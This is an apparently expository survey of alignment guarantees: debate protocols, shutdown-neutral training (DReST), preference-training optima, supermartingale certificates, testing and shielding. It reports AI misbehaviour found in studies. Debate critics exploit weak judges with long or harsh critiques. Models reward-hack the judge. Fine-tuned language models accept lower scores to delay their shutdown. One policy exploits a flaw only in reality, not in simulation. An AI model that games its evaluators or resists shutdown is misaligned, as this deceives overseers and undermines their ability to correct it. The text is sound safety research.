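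The agent must also pursue its learned goal competently in the new situation. This is premise 2 with the learned goal in place of the designer's reward.

The uniform choice is harder to defend, because learning algorithms favor some tied policies over others. The courier with the coded doors goes east every time, although "go to the red door" fits its training just as well. An agent that has often obeyed a stop command in training may also obey one in a new situation. If there is a 50% chance that its goal includes obeying such commands, and the choice is otherwise uniform, the probability that it shuts down is 55%. But if training rewarded the agent for finishing its tasks despite interruptions, that probability could be well below 10%.

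## Debate, shutdown and preference training

Several methods for aligning AI systems have guarantees of the same form as those for temporal-logic rewards. Debate has a theorem about two players who play perfectly, and a reward meant to stop agents from resisting shutdown has a theorem about its optimal policies. Preference training, which developers use to fit language models to human judgements, has an optimum given by a one-line formula. Researchers have trained systems with all three, so we can compare the results with the theorems.

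### Debate under optimal play

In *AI safety via debate*, Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018) proposed training AI systems through debate on questions too hard for people to judge directly. Two agents each give an answer, then take turns making short statements. A human judge picks the winner, and one agent's gain is the other's loss.

Suppose the question is how many primes are below 1,024. The correct answer is 172, but Alice claims 173. She must also say how many lie below 512 and how many above. The true numbers are 97 and 75, so at least one of hers is wrong, and Bob points to it. Alice then must split that half the same way. After ten rounds they disagree about whether a single number is prime, which the judge can check. Since a perfect opponent would expose any false count, Alice does best to give the true one.

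The central theorem generalises this to PSPACE, the class of problems that a computer can solve using memory that grows only polynomially with the size of the question. Each such problem has a fast judge for which optimal play gives the right answer. The proof restates the question as whether there is a move x₀ such that for every reply x₁ there is a move x₂, and so on, until a quick check succeeds. Alice chooses the "there is" moves and Bob the "for every" moves. Alice can always win if the answer is yes, and Bob can if it is no.

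Irving and colleagues call these results analogies. They consider it an empirical question whether lying is harder than refuting a lie, and they only hope that gradient descent will find approximate equilibria and stay near them. In their one experiment, an image classifier saw six pixels of a handwritten digit. Its accuracy rose from 59.4% to 88.9% when two competing agents chose the pixels.

### Arguments with a flaw nobody can find

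An optimal debater finds any flaw in the opponent's argument, however much computation that takes. Real debaters can't do this, which leads to the obfuscated arguments problem that Beth Barnes described in 2020.

*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) illustrates the problem of obfuscated arguments with a number x that is the product of two large primes. Alice claims that x is prime. Both players can tell from a fast test that she is wrong. But Alice divides the possible factors up to √x into, for example, ten intervals and claims that none of them contains a factor. To refute her, Bob must pick the interval that contains one, and pick correctly again each time she divides it further, which amounts to factoring x. If he guesses, he picks an interval without a factor nine times out of ten. Alice's claim about that interval is true, so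 she wins the debate even though x is not prime.

*Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (2023) guarantees that an honest debater can win with limited computing time. But according to Brown-Cohen and colleagues, the debaters must then write out the whole argument in a form people can check, which loses the main advantage of splitting it into parts.

In prover-estimator debate, Alice, the prover, splits her claim into subclaims. Bob, the estimator, no longer has to find the flaw and instead gives a joint probability distribution over which subclaims are true. Alice then picks a subclaim and says whether Bob's probability for it is too high or too low. She gets a reward in proportion to his error if she is right about the direction, and a penalty in proportion to it if she is wrong.

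In the factoring example, Bob can say that exactly one of the ten subclaims is false and that each is 90% likely to be true. The claim that x is prime then has probability 0, as it should. If Alice picks an interval at random and says that 90% is too low, she gains 0.1 nine times out of ten and loses 0.9 once, which averages to zero. She could gain on average only by locating the factor.

This protection can also help a dishonest Bob. If x really is prime, he can give the same probabilities, and an honest Alice gains only 0.1 by correcting any one of them. The proof therefore assumes that arguments are stable. A decomposition is ρ-stable if, whenever each subclaim is wrong with probability at most ε, the conclusion is wrong with probability at most ρε. An argument that needs all ten of its subclaims has ρ = 10. If two thirds of studies support a drug, the claim that most of them do has a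 ρ of only 4, because reversing the majority requires overturning a quarter of the favourable studies.

Payments also grow by a factor of ρ from each round to the next. Suppose Bob's probability for a conclusion is off by δ. Either that probability conflicts with his probabilities for the subclaims, and Alice can profit from the conflict, or at least one of the subclaim probabilities is off by δ/ρ or more. Because payments grow, an error of δ/ρ in the next round is worth as much as an error of δ in this one. In the last round, human judgement replaces Bob's estimates, so he can't put off the correction any longer.

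### The equilibrium that the proof needs

The theorem concerns a Stackelberg equilibrium, in which one player commits to a strategy and the other then chooses the best reply. Alice has to commit first, because the proof constructs Bob's strategy from hers. Besides stability, it requires that some strategy available to Alice answers every subclaim correctly. If there are d levels of subclaims, Alice then gives the right answer with probability above 1 − 5ε in every approximate equilibrium, provided that the approximation error is below

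ε/ρ^(d+1)

Unlike most of the theorems in earlier sections, this one covers policies that fall short of the best, but only by a tiny margin. With ε = 0.01, ρ = 4 and d = 5, Alice is right more than 95% of the time if both players are within 0.01/4⁶, or about 2.4 millionths, of their best payoffs. By comparison, the payoff from the last round alone can be as high as 1. The theorem also allows the assumptions about stability and correct answers to fail on at most 2.4 millionths of the questions. A training run that stops at a local optimum could easily fall outside the payoff margin.

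Bob's strategy can also be large. Its size grows with 2^(3q), where q is the number of subclaims at each level, so ten subclaims contribute a factor of about a billion. Brown-Cohen and colleagues treat q as a small constant.

If an argument is unstable, the protocol may reject it even if it is correct, but an honest Bob can still defeat it if it is false. Brown-Cohen and colleagues regard this as erring on the side of safety. The main theorem in an earlier version was wrong because its definition of stability used conditional probabilities. The corrected definition uses each subclaim's overall probability and is equivalent to a known measure from the theory of Boolean functions, which *How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (2026) studies further.

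### What debate training delivered

Training experiments have used much simpler games. Arnesen, Rein and Michael (2024), in *Training Language Models to Win Debates With Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy*, found that language-model judges answered reading-comprehension questions more accurately when the debaters had trained to win debates. The judges' accuracy did not improve when a single model had trained to persuade them without an opponent.

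In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) trained a model of the Gemini 2.5 Flash class on competition-style mathematics. The model plays both Alice, who writes a solution, and Bob, who writes a critique. The judge is a weaker model that solves only about two thirds of the problems itself and never sees the correct answers. It votes eight times on whether Alice's answer is correct. Alice's reward is the share of votes in her favour, and Bob gets the rest.

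| Training signal | Peak accuracy on new problems |
|---|---|
| Judge alone | 72.6% |
| Judge with debate | 74.7% |
| Correct answers | 77.3% |

Debate closed 45% of the gap between the judge and the correct answers, but Kenton and colleagues consider what happened after accuracy peaked more important. With the judge alone, the reward kept rising while accuracy fell, because the model learned to write wrong solutions that the judge accepted. With debate, accuracy stayed near its peak. This stability matters more than the two extra points because nobody can tell when to stop training where no correct answers exist.

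The result depended on a word limit for the critiques. In early runs without one, Bob's critiques grew longer and, because the judge favoured long texts, he eventually won on almost every problem. Limits of up to 150 words prevented this, but they also keep Bob from explaining complicated errors. Kenton and colleagues think that exploiting the judge is "probably the default result" of debate training unless designers restrict the players.

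*Research update RL on debate games shows proposal accuracy* describes a similar experiment that had no such protection, with a Qwen model as the debater and a small Llama model as the judge. The critic learned to attack every solution in harsh, emotive language. In the longer version of the game, it first agreed with the solution and then condemned it in its final turn, when the other player could no longer reply. The judge rejected more and more correct solutions, but the solutions kept improving, perhaps because the judge was still slightly more likely to accept a better one. The plotted results come from a single random seed.

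These failures would remain even if training reached the optimum. If long or harsh critiques sway the judge, they are Bob's best strategy, and better training would make him use them more. Irving and colleagues' theorem doesn't cover such a judge because it assumes the judge's final check is always correct. The word limit helped by changing the rules of the game. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (2026) still lists exploitation of judges as an open problem.

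### A reward for not caring about shutdown

An agent that gets more reward the longer it runs has a reason to resist shutdown. In *Towards shutdownable agents via stochastic choice*, Thornley, Roman and colleagues (2024) want to remove this reason by training agents to have preferences only between runs of the same length. Between runs of different lengths, the agent should have no preference, meaning that it chooses at random.

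Their test agents collect coins on a small grid, where they can press a button that delays shutdown. The agent goes through a series of runs on the same grid, and its reward for a coin of value c in run i is

λ^(N − (i − 1)/k) · c/m

Here N counts the earlier runs in the series with the same length as this one, k is the number of possible lengths, m is the most the agent could collect in a run of this length, and λ is between 0 and 1. Thornley and colleagues call this DReST, for "discounted reward for same-length trajectories". Suppose λ = 0.9, there are two possible lengths, and eight of the first ten runs were long. In the eleventh run, the factor in front of c/m is 0.9³ = 0.73 if the agent chooses a long run again and 0.9⁻³ = 1.37 if it chooses a short one. The agent can't remember earlier runs, so it can't alternate between lengths and has to randomise.

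According to the theorem, every optimal policy for a series of two or more runs is maximally useful and maximally neutral. Usefulness is the share of the available coins that the agent collects, given the length it chose. Neutrality is the entropy of its choice of length. With two lengths, neutrality is 1 if the agent is equally likely to choose either and 0 if it always chooses the same one.

The factor in front of c/m is always positive, so collecting more coins increases the reward, and an optimal policy must be maximally useful. Dividing by m gives the best run of each length the same reward before the factor applies. In a series of two runs, the factor for the second is √λ if the agent repeats its first choice and the larger 1/√λ if it doesn't. If the agent chooses the long run with probability p, it repeats itself with probability p² + (1 − p)². This probability is lowest at p = ½,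 so choosing both lengths equally often is optimal.

For longer series, the argument can fail. If the agent seldom chooses a length, N stays low for that length while (i − 1)/k keeps growing, so the bonus for choosing it grows exponentially. After j runs, the expected factor for the next run is

λ^(−j/2) · [p(pλ + 1 − p)^j + (1 − p)((1 − p)λ + p)^j]

Thornley and colleagues used λ = 0.9 and 64 runs. For an agent that collects all it can, this expression sums to 66.9 at p = ½ but 67.6 at p = 0.69. The optimal policy therefore chooses one length more often than the other, and its neutrality is only about 0.90. With 32 runs, as in the later experiments, p = ½ is optimal again and the theorem's conclusion holds.

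After training, the DReST agents in the 64-run experiment averaged 0.99 for neutrality and 0.90 for usefulness. Agents trained only to collect coins scored 0.20 and 0.94. The DReST agents were thus more neutral than an optimal policy would be. This may be because training credited each choice only with the reward from its own run. The agent would then shift towards whichever length currently gave more reward until both gave the same, at p = ½. If so, the agents became neutral because training did not maximise the total reward.

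### From grids to language models

In *Towards Shutdownable Agents*, Cullen, Garland and colleagues (2026) replaced the table with neural networks and tested the agents on unfamiliar grids. Neutrality fell to 0.75 with one training algorithm and 0.77 with another. An agent would score 0.75 by choosing the same length 79% of the time. Usefulness was about 0.75, which was 11% and 18% higher than for agents trained only to collect coins. Cullen and colleagues suspect that randomising keeps the agents from overfitting to the training grids.

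The forum version, *Towards shutdownable agents*, adds results for two language models with eight billion parameters each. After fine-tuning on 2,048 prompts, both chose almost evenly between long and short runs on new kinds of task, and almost never picked a worse run when a better one of the same length was available.

Random choice between run lengths is meant to produce an agent that won't accept a lower score to delay its shutdown. Thornley and colleagues argue that it does so in competent agents, because an agent content to let chance decide how long it runs has no reason to give anything up to change the odds. To test this, they gave the models 500 prompts in which the models could make a longer run more likely by accepting a lower score at every length. A fully neutral agent would never do so.

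| Model | Probability of delaying shutdown | Prompts where delay was the likeliest choice |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 62% → 30% | 59% → 1% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 42% → 23% | 53% → 0% |

Training roughly halved the probability of delaying shutdown but left it well above zero. Llama also became reluctant to delay shutdown even when doing so would have raised its score at every run length, so part of what it learned seems to be to avoid that option altogether. The researchers acknowledge that their agents and tasks are simple. They say that making advanced agents reliably neutral might be as hard as aligning them, but they expect it to be easier because a run's length is easy to observe.

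Thorstad (2026), in *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, objects to the goal of making agents neutral and useful. Given a choice between one coin in a short run and a thousand in a long one, a neutral agent chooses the short run half the time. It still earns the highest possible usefulness score, because the score compares each run only with others of the same length. Cullen and colleagues concede that total coins would be closer to what people mean by usefulness, but maximising the total would require a preference for long runs. A maximally neutral and useful agent can therefore give up any amount of value, even if training works perfectly.

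### The optimum of preference training

In preference training, people compare pairs of answers from a language model, and developers fit a reward model r that gives preferred answers higher scores. They then train the language model to earn a high reward without moving too far from its starting point π_ref. For a given prompt, the objective is

J(π) = Σ π(y) · [r(y) − β log(π(y)/π_ref(y))]

where the sum runs over all answers y, and β sets the price of moving away from π_ref. To find the maximum, define

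π\*(y) = π_ref(y) · exp(r(y)/β) / Z

where Z is the number that makes the probabilities add up to 1. Taking logarithms gives r(y) = β log(π\*(y)/π_ref(y)) + β log Z. If we put this into the objective, π_ref cancels:

J(π) = β log Z − β Σ π(y) log(π(y)/π\*(y))

The remaining sum is the Kullback–Leibler divergence between π and π\*. It is zero if they are equal and positive otherwise, so π\* is the only optimal policy. For example, suppose the model starts with a 90% probability of giving answer A and 10% of giving answer B, and B's reward is higher by 0.3. At β = 0.1, the optimal policy multiplies the odds of B by e³, or about 20, which raises its probability to 69%.

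This objective has a single optimal policy, π\*, and any nearly optimal policy must be close to it. A policy that falls short of the maximum by ε has a KL divergence of ε/β from π\*. By Pinsker's inequality, the probability it gives to any set of answers is then within √(ε/(2β)) of the probability π\* gives. For β = 0.1 and ε = 0.001, that is about 7 percentage points. The bound doesn't establish whether training gets that close to the maximum.

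*Preference Learning Algorithms Do Not Learn Preference Rankings* (2024) measured how often trained models give the preferred answer of a pair a higher probability than the rejected one. The models fell far short of the accuracy that the formula implies for perfect optimisation. Even the optimum need not rank every pair correctly. If 60% of people prefer answer B to answer A, then at β = 0.1 the optimum multiplies the odds of B relative to A by (0.6/0.4)¹⁰, or about 58. If the starting model gave A 100 times the probability of B, the optimum still ranks A first.

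The explanation for the larger gap concerns direct preference optimisation (DPO), which uses the formula for π\* to train on the comparisons without a separate reward model. For a preferred answer w and a rejected answer l, its loss is log(1 + e^(−M)), where

M = β log(π(w)/π_ref(w)) − β log(π(l)/π_ref(l))

Suppose the starting model makes l e^c times as likely as w. The trained model then ranks the pair correctly only if M exceeds βc, and c can be large for long answers. If both answers have 200 tokens and the starting model considers each token of l 28% more likely on average, c is about 50. At β = 0.1, M then has to exceed 5, so the loss must fall from 0.69 to below 0.007. The pair's weight in the gradient also drops from 0.5 to 0.007 by then, so the pair has almost no further effect on training. In practice, rankings that start out wrong rarely flip, though a model can make the preferred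 answer far more likely than before and still rank it second.

### Accurate reward models that teach slowly

Developers who use a separate reward model usually judge it by how often it ranks pairs of answers correctly. *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (2025), by Razin and colleagues, proves that even a perfectly accurate reward model can make training very slow if its rewards vary little among the answers the language model tends to give.

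A policy with one softmax score per answer shows why. If V is the average reward and we leave out the penalty for moving away from π_ref, the squared length of the gradient is

Σ π(y)² · (r(y) − V)²

Since no probability exceeds 1, this is at most Σ π(y)(r(y) − V)², the variance of the reward. When the variance is small, the gradient is small, no matter how accurate the ranking is.

Suppose a model starts with equal probabilities for three answers whose true values are 1, 0.9 and 0. Reward model A ranks them correctly but scores them 0.01, 0.009 and 0. Reward model B swaps the top two and scores them 0.9, 1 and 0. With exact gradients and a step size of 1, training on B brings the average true value above 0.8 in four steps, while training on A takes nearly 400. With unlimited training, A would give the better result, because it leads to the best answer and B leads to the second best.

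A designer could speed up A by multiplying all its rewards by 100. Such a fix is harder to find when the variance is low only for some prompts, or only for a particular language model. Suppose a reward model separates excellent answers from poor ones but gives all poor ones nearly the same score. It works well for a language model that produces both kinds of answer, but provides almost no signal to one that produces only poor answers. The best reward model therefore depends on the language model being trained. Experiments with models of up to eight billion parameters agreed with the theory.

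### Low error and high regret

In *The Perils of Optimizing Learned Reward Functions*, Fluri, Lang and colleagues (2025) examine the opposite case, in which optimisation succeeds but the reward model is flawed. In what they call an error-regret mismatch, the reward model has a low average error on its training distribution, but the policy that maximises the learned reward has high regret, meaning its true return is far below the best possible.

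Suppose a harmful answer makes up 0.1% of the data. Its true value is 0, but the reward model scores it 1. All other answers have a true value of 0.9, and the reward model scores them correctly. The reward model's average error on this data is only 0.001. A policy that maximises the learned reward always gives the harmful answer, so its regret is 0.9, the largest possible.

Staying close to the starting model helps only if β is high enough. If the starting model gives the harmful answer 0.1% of the time, the optimum π\* gives it 0.7% of the time at β = 0.05 but 96% of the time at β = 0.01. If the reward model scored the harmful answer at 2 instead of 1, its average error would be only 0.002, but π\* would give that answer more than 99.99% of the time even at β = 0.05. Fluri and colleagues prove that the mismatch can persist under this kind of regularisation.

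They also prove that, for any given data distribution that covers every possibility, a low enough average error does guarantee low regret. In the one-step case, if every answer makes up at least a share d of the data, an average error of ε means that no single error exceeds ε/d, so the regret is at most 2ε/d. With 1,000 equally common answers, keeping the regret below 0.1 requires an average error below 0.00005. There are roughly 10⁴⁷⁰ possible 100-token answers, so d is at most about 10⁻⁴⁷⁰, and no one could train a reward model accurate enough to meet the condition.

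## Guarantees about the policy that training returns

A developer who cannot show that training reached an optimum can still seek guarantees about the policy it returned. They can prove that the policy meets its specification, test it on many runs, block its unsafe actions while it operates, or accept a change to it only if data show that the change does no harm. None of these approaches needs premise 2, so they also work when training stopped at a local optimum or ran out of time. They have other requirements, such as a model of the environment or many test runs.

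### Checking a policy in a finite model

If the environment has finitely many states and the designer knows every transition probability, a program can compute a policy's satisfaction probability exactly. *Mungojerrie* (Hahn, Perez and colleagues, 2021) presents a tool that does this after training. The tool learns a policy with Q-learning or a similar algorithm, fixes the policy's choices, and passes the resulting Markov chain to a model checker. Roughly, the checker finds the groups of states that a run can never leave, picks out those in which the automaton accepts, and solves linear equations for the probability of reaching one of them.

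In their example, a gambler starts with 5 coins and bets on fair coin tosses until she has 7 or none. She can bet one, two or three coins on each toss, as long as the bet can't take her below 0 or above 7. The specification requires her to reach 7 without being down to one coin more than once. The tool learned a strategy that never lets her fall to one coin, and it succeeds with probability 5/7, or 71%, which is the best possible. If training had returned "always bet one coin" instead, the checker would have computed a success probability of 25/36, or 69%.

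The check can reveal failures that an optimality guarantee does not rule out. Hahn and colleagues compared two automata for the formula "eventually always x, or always eventually y". Both are correct, so the guarantee for optimal policies holds with either. But with one of them, the policy must guess when x will hold forever, and a long stretch of x can lead it to guess too early. After 2,000 episodes on a model with two long chains of states, most of the policies Q-learning found with that automaton satisfied the formula only half the time, while it reliably found a perfect policy with the other automaton.

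Model checking takes more computation as the number of states grows. A robot with ten sensors that each have ten possible readings already has 10 billion states. The result also depends on the model being right. If the patrol robot breaks down once in a million rounds and this is missing from the model, the checker returns 1 for "always eventually station", although the true probability is 0.

### A function that falls on average

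The position and speed of a car vary continuously, so no program can list its states one by one. Proofs about such systems use an idea that also works for the gambler. Every bet is fair, so her expected wealth stays at 5 whatever she does. If she reaches 7 with probability p, her expected wealth is at least 7p, because she never has less than 0. So p is at most 5/7 for every strategy. This bound holds for games of any length, although we only looked at what happens in a single bet.

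A supermartingale is a random quantity whose expected next value is never higher than its current value. Žikelić, Lechner and colleagues (2022), in *Learning Control Policies for Stochastic Systems with Reach-avoid Guarantees*, use this idea to prove that a policy reaches a goal without entering an unsafe area. To show that it succeeds with probability at least p, we need a function V of the state that meets four conditions:

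- V is never negative.
- V is at most 1 wherever a run can start.
- V is at least 1/(1 − p) in every unsafe state.
- Outside the goal, V falls by at least a fixed amount ε on average at each step, as long as it is no higher than 1/(1 − p).

Suppose a staircase is 10 metres from a robot's office, and the robot starts between them, 2 metres from the office. The policy steers towards the office, but the floor is slippery, so each step takes the robot 1 metre closer with probability 0.8 and 1 metre further away with probability 0.2. If x is the robot's distance from the office, we can try V(x) = x/2, which is 1 at the start and 5 at the stairs. Each step lowers V by ½ with probability 0.8 and raises it by ½ with probability 0.2, so V falls by 0.3 on average. Setting 1/(1 − p) = 5 gives p = 0.8, so the robot reaches the office safely with probability at least 0.8.

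The proof first bounds f, the probability that V ever climbs to 5. Suppose each run stops when that happens or when the robot reaches the office. Since V is never negative, its average is then at least 5f. That average started at 1 and never rose, so f is at most 1/5. The proof then shows that the robot can't wander forever. V falls by 0.3 per step on average and can't go below 0, so the average run length is at most 1/0.3, or about 3.3 steps.

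The function V(x) = 3^(x − 2) gives a much better bound for the same policy. It is also 1 at the start, but it is 6,561 at the stairs. A step divides V by 3 with probability 0.8 and multiplies it by 3 with probability 0.2, so on average V shrinks to 87% of its previous value. The probability of falling down the stairs is therefore at most 1/6,561, or 0.015%. The true probability is 0.0014%. A weak certificate may reflect a poor choice of V rather than a poor policy. Similarly, a failed search for a certificate doesn't show that a policy is unsafe.

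### Certificates for neural policies

Žikelić and colleagues represent both the policy and V as neural networks and alternate between a learner and a verifier to find them. The learner trains the networks to meet the conditions at sampled states. The verifier checks the conditions everywhere and returns any states where they fail, which the learner adds to its training data. This repeats until the verifier finds no violations or time runs out.

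To check infinitely many states, the verifier uses a grid and a bound K on how quickly the average change in V can vary between states. If every state lies within 0.1 of a grid point and K is 2, an average fall of more than 0.2 at every grid point proves that V falls on average at every state. K depends on the slopes of the policy, of V and of the environment's dynamics, so verification requires knowing those dynamics and the distribution of the noise. According to *Neural Proofs for Sound Verification and Control of Complex Systems* (Abate, 2025), training the networks generally takes only samples, but the final check uses full knowledge of the model.

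On three small control tasks, the method certified success probabilities of 90% to 93%. In another experiment, more relevant to policies that come straight from reinforcement learning, Žikelić and colleagues trained policies only briefly, with a reward for reaching the goal and a penalty for entering the unsafe area, and then looked for certificates.

| Task | Policy left as it was | Policy retrained along with V |
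|---|---|---|
| Two-dimensional linear system | none found | 96.7% |
| Collision avoidance | none found | 80.9% |
| Inverted pendulum | none found | none found |

The certificates in the right-hand column apply to the retrained policies, not the ones that reinforcement learning produced, so a developer who uses this method has to deploy the retrained policy. By contrast, *Neural Continuous-Time Supermartingale Certificates* (2024) gives a method for certifying a policy for a continuous-time system without changing the policy, and illustrates the method on an inverted pendulum with a neural controller.

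High success probabilities are hard to certify because V must climb steeply, which requires a very fine grid. For 99.9999%, V must rise from 1 to a million between the starting area and the unsafe one. In *Policy Verification in Stochastic Dynamical Systems Using Logarithmic Neural Certificates*, Badings, Koops and colleagues (2024) train a network to represent the logarithm of V, which only has to rise from 0 to 13.8, and compute tighter bounds on the networks' slopes. With both changes, they certified 99.9999% on four two-dimensional tasks in under three minutes on average.

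Training a policy for longer with reinforcement learning did not reliably make it easier to certify. In several of Badings and colleagues' tests, the loop succeeded when it started from a policy trained for 10,000 steps but ran out of time with one trained for a million. These policies were trained without a penalty for steep slopes, so longer training may have made them steeper.

### How large a system researchers can certify

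The number of grid points grows exponentially with the number of dimensions. With 100 points along each axis, a two-dimensional system needs 10,000 points, a four-dimensional one 100 million, and a ten-dimensional one 10²⁰. Badings and colleagues certified a 99.99% guarantee on a four-dimensional task within 90 minutes, but in only five of ten attempts.

*Training with Hard Constraints* (Kong, Escobar et al., 2026) goes further by building the check into training. The method divides the state space into cells and computes the worst possible violation in each one. The training loss adds up these violations, so a loss of zero proves that the certificate is valid. This works for up to five dimensions. For larger systems, the method uses random samples instead of cells, which works for at least ten dimensions but gives a weaker guarantee. With high confidence, the conditions hold everywhere except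 in a small region. If every run must pass through that region, the policy could fail every time.

*SCORE* (2026) uses a statistical method to certify regions of attraction, the sets of starting points from which a system settles into a resting state, in up to 500 dimensions. In its comparison, neural certificates checked by a logical solver reached only two dimensions, and an algebraic method reached 20.

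| Method | Largest system | Strength of the guarantee |
|---|---|---|
| Badings and colleagues | 4 dimensions | complete proof |
| Kong and colleagues, cells | 5 dimensions | complete proof |
| Kong and colleagues, samples | at least 10 dimensions | holds outside a small region |
| *SCORE* | 500 dimensions | statistical |

For comparison, the joint angles and speeds of a robot with 20 joints already make up 40 dimensions.

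### Certificates for tasks that never end

Unlike a reach-avoid task, which ends when the robot reaches its goal, a patrol never ends. In *Stochastic Omega-Regular Verification and Control with Supermartingales*, Abate, Giacobbe and Roy (2024) give certificates for every ω-regular specification, and so for every LTL formula. They translate the formula into an automaton with pairs of state sets (A, B). A run satisfies a pair if it visits A only finitely often or B infinitely often. For "always eventually station", A contains every state and B contains the station.

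The certificate for a pair is again a function V that is never negative. V must fall by at least ε on average in states in A but not in B. It may rise by up to a fixed amount in B, and it must not rise on average anywhere else. Suppose a run visited A infinitely often but B only finitely often. After the last visit to B, V would fall by at least ε on average at every visit to A and would not rise on average in between, so it would eventually have to drop below 0. A convergence theorem for random processes makes this argument precise and shows that such runs have probability 0.

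If the slippery corridor has a station at x = 0 and no stairs, V(x) = x is a certificate for the patrol, because V falls by 0.6 on average at every step away from the station. Now suppose a policy breaks the robot with probability 1/10,000 at each visit, like the policy that earned 99% of the maximum reward but was certain to fail eventually. This policy has no certificate, because V would have to keep falling forever after the robot breaks.

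Abate, Giacobbe and Roy used a solver to find certificates for eleven small benchmarks, each in at most 29 seconds. In one, the temperature of a room must eventually stay within 3 degrees of a target despite random fluctuations, and the solver found the heating controller and its certificate together in 4 seconds. These controllers and certificates were simple formulas whose coefficients the solver had to choose, not neural networks.

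Their certificates can only prove that a specification is satisfied with probability 1. *Supermartingale Certificates for Quantitative Omega-regular Verification and Control* (Henzinger, Mallik and colleagues, 2025) extends the idea to any probability. Its running example is a point that moves by a random amount between −2 and 1 at each step. The point starts between 2 and 3, gets stuck if it ever passes 100, and has to visit the region at or below 0 infinitely often. The probability of failure is less than 10⁻⁶⁰, but it isn't 0, so a certificate for probability 1 can't exist.

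Some correct systems also lack a certificate because the conditions are too strict. *Complete ω-Regular Supermartingale Certificates* (Abate and Ichtchenko, 2026) describes a casino that lends money. A gambler bets a dollar at a time, on a fair coin while solvent and on an unfavourable one while in debt. With probability 1, the gambler eventually stays in debt forever, but the expected number of solvent rounds is infinite. A certificate that fell by an average of ε in every solvent round would limit that number to V/ε, where V is its starting value, so no such certificate exists. The paper gives rules under which every correct system with countably many states has a certificate, though it may still be very hard to find.

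Reinforcement learning could help to find such a certificate. *Value Functions as Supermartingale Certificates* (Abate, Contro and colleagues, 2026) starts from the same gap between optimal and trained policies. It shows that, with a suitable reward and under some further conditions, a policy's value function also serves as a certificate if the policy satisfies the specification with probability 1. The policy need not be optimal. Suppose a robot moves one step closer to its station each time and then stays there, earning 1 for each step it spends at the station. At γ = 0.9, its value is 10 at the station and 10 · 0.9ⁿ from n steps away. Subtracting the value from 10 gives 2.71 at three steps away, then 1.9, 1 and 0, so the result falls at every step until the robot arrives, as a certificate should.

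Many training algorithms already estimate a value function, so this would give them a candidate certificate with little extra work. Abate, Contro and colleagues tested the idea only in finite gridworlds, where they computed the values exactly and confirmed the results with a model checker. In a larger system, a network's estimate would be slightly wrong. The error could make the check fail, but a bad policy still couldn't pass, because the conditions have to hold in every state.

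### Testing

Testing needs no model of the environment, and it works for a policy of any size. If a policy fails in a share q of runs, the probability that n independent runs show no failure is (1 − q)ⁿ. For q = 0.1% and n = 3,000, this is about 5%. So after 3,000 runs without a failure, we have 95% confidence that the failure rate is below about 0.1%. At the same confidence, n runs without a failure give an upper limit of about 3/n, so a limit of one in a million takes about 3 million runs. A single failure in 3,000 runs raises the upper limit to about 0.16%.

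The calculation assumes that the developer chose the policy before seeing the test results. Suppose a training run saves 100 checkpoints, each of which fails 0.2% of the time. Each one has a 0.25% chance of completing 3,000 test runs without a failure, but the chance that at least one does is 22%. A developer who tests all the checkpoints and keeps one that had no failures needs to test it again on new runs.

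The result also applies only to situations drawn in the same way as the tests. Suppose the courier fails in 5% of runs in buildings with glass doors and never fails elsewhere. If 1% of the test buildings have glass doors, the failure rate in testing is 0.05%, and 3,000 runs have a 22% chance of showing no failures. In a district where every building has glass doors, 5% of runs fail. A policy can also behave differently because it is being watched. In Langlois and Everitt's experiment, the evolution strategy learned to exploit the flaw in reality but not in simulation, so no number of tests in simulation would have revealed the problem.

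Some failures don't show up in runs of realistic length. If the patrol robot has a one-in-a-billion risk of breaking down on each visit, it is certain to break down eventually, but a developer would almost certainly miss the risk in 3,000 runs of 100 visits each. For "eventually reach the office", a run in which the robot hasn't arrived yet is neither a success nor a failure, so the tester has to set a deadline, which changes the specification.

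### Shielding

A designer can put a filter between the policy and the environment instead of examining the policy. Alshiekh and colleagues introduced this method for reinforcement learning in *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding* (2018). Their filter, called a shield, checks each action the policy chooses and replaces any that could make a violation unavoidable. Alternatively, the shield can give the policy a list of safe actions to choose from.

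To build a shield, the designer writes the safety requirement as an automaton and describes which transitions are possible in the environment, but not their probabilities. A program then treats the problem as a game in which the environment always produces the worst possible outcome. It starts with all states that don't violate the requirement and repeatedly removes any state where every action could lead to a violation or to a removed state, until there are none left to remove. The robot can stay safe forever from any state that remains, and the shield allows only actions that are certain to keep it among these states.

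Suppose a robot is d tiles from a staircase and moves at v tiles per step. At each step it can speed up by 1, slow down by 1 or keep its speed, and it then moves forward at the new speed. It falls if it moves d tiles or more. If it brakes at every step from speed v, it moves another (v − 1) + (v − 2) + … + 1 = v(v − 1)/2 tiles before stopping, so it can stop in time exactly when d > v(v − 1)/2. At speed 3 and distance 6, keeping its speed would leave it at speed 3 and distance 3, where it could no longer stop, and speeding up would be worse. The shield therefore allows only braking.

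The shield works for any policy, even one that chooses at random, and it protects the robot during training. The guarantee covers the policy and the shield together. If the shield always corrects the robot's mistakes without reducing its reward, the policy may never learn to brake by itself, in which case the designer can't safely remove the shield after training.

Wang, Cohen and colleagues (2026), in *Unified Overview of Safety Certificate Functions*, describe similar filters for systems with continuous states. A filter consists of a fallback policy, a monitor that checks whether a proposed action is safe, and a rule for intervening. The system stays safe if it starts in the set of states that the fallback policy can keep safe and the filter rejects every action that fails the monitor's test. One kind of filter intervenes only at the edge of the safe set, which leaves the policy as much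 freedom as possible but can make the system jerk back and forth. Another replaces each proposed action with the closest safe action, which gives smoother corrections.

A certificate function can mark the boundary of the safe set. In the staircase example, h = d − 1 − v(v − 1)/2 is 0 or more exactly when the robot can still stop. Such formulas are rare, so designers usually have to compute the set numerically or train a network to approximate it. Wang and colleagues show a numerical solution for a five-dimensional model of a car on a race track. They recommend learned certificates for high-dimensional systems, but a learned function guarantees safety only after it has been verified.

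### When the shield's model is wrong

A shield built from a wrong model can allow dangerous actions. Suppose the floor is wet, so each attempt to brake fails with probability 1%, but the model leaves out these failures. The shield lets the robot get within 4 tiles of the stairs at speed 3, because the robot can still stop from there if it brakes three times in a row. If any of the three attempts fails, the robot falls, so it falls in about 3% of these approaches. If the robot earns more reward for going fast, it will learn to get this close often, because the shield permits it.

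The designer could add brake failure to the model as a possible outcome. But the shield is designed for the worst case, which would then include brakes that fail every time. The only safe states would be those in which the robot stands still, so the shield would block every movement.

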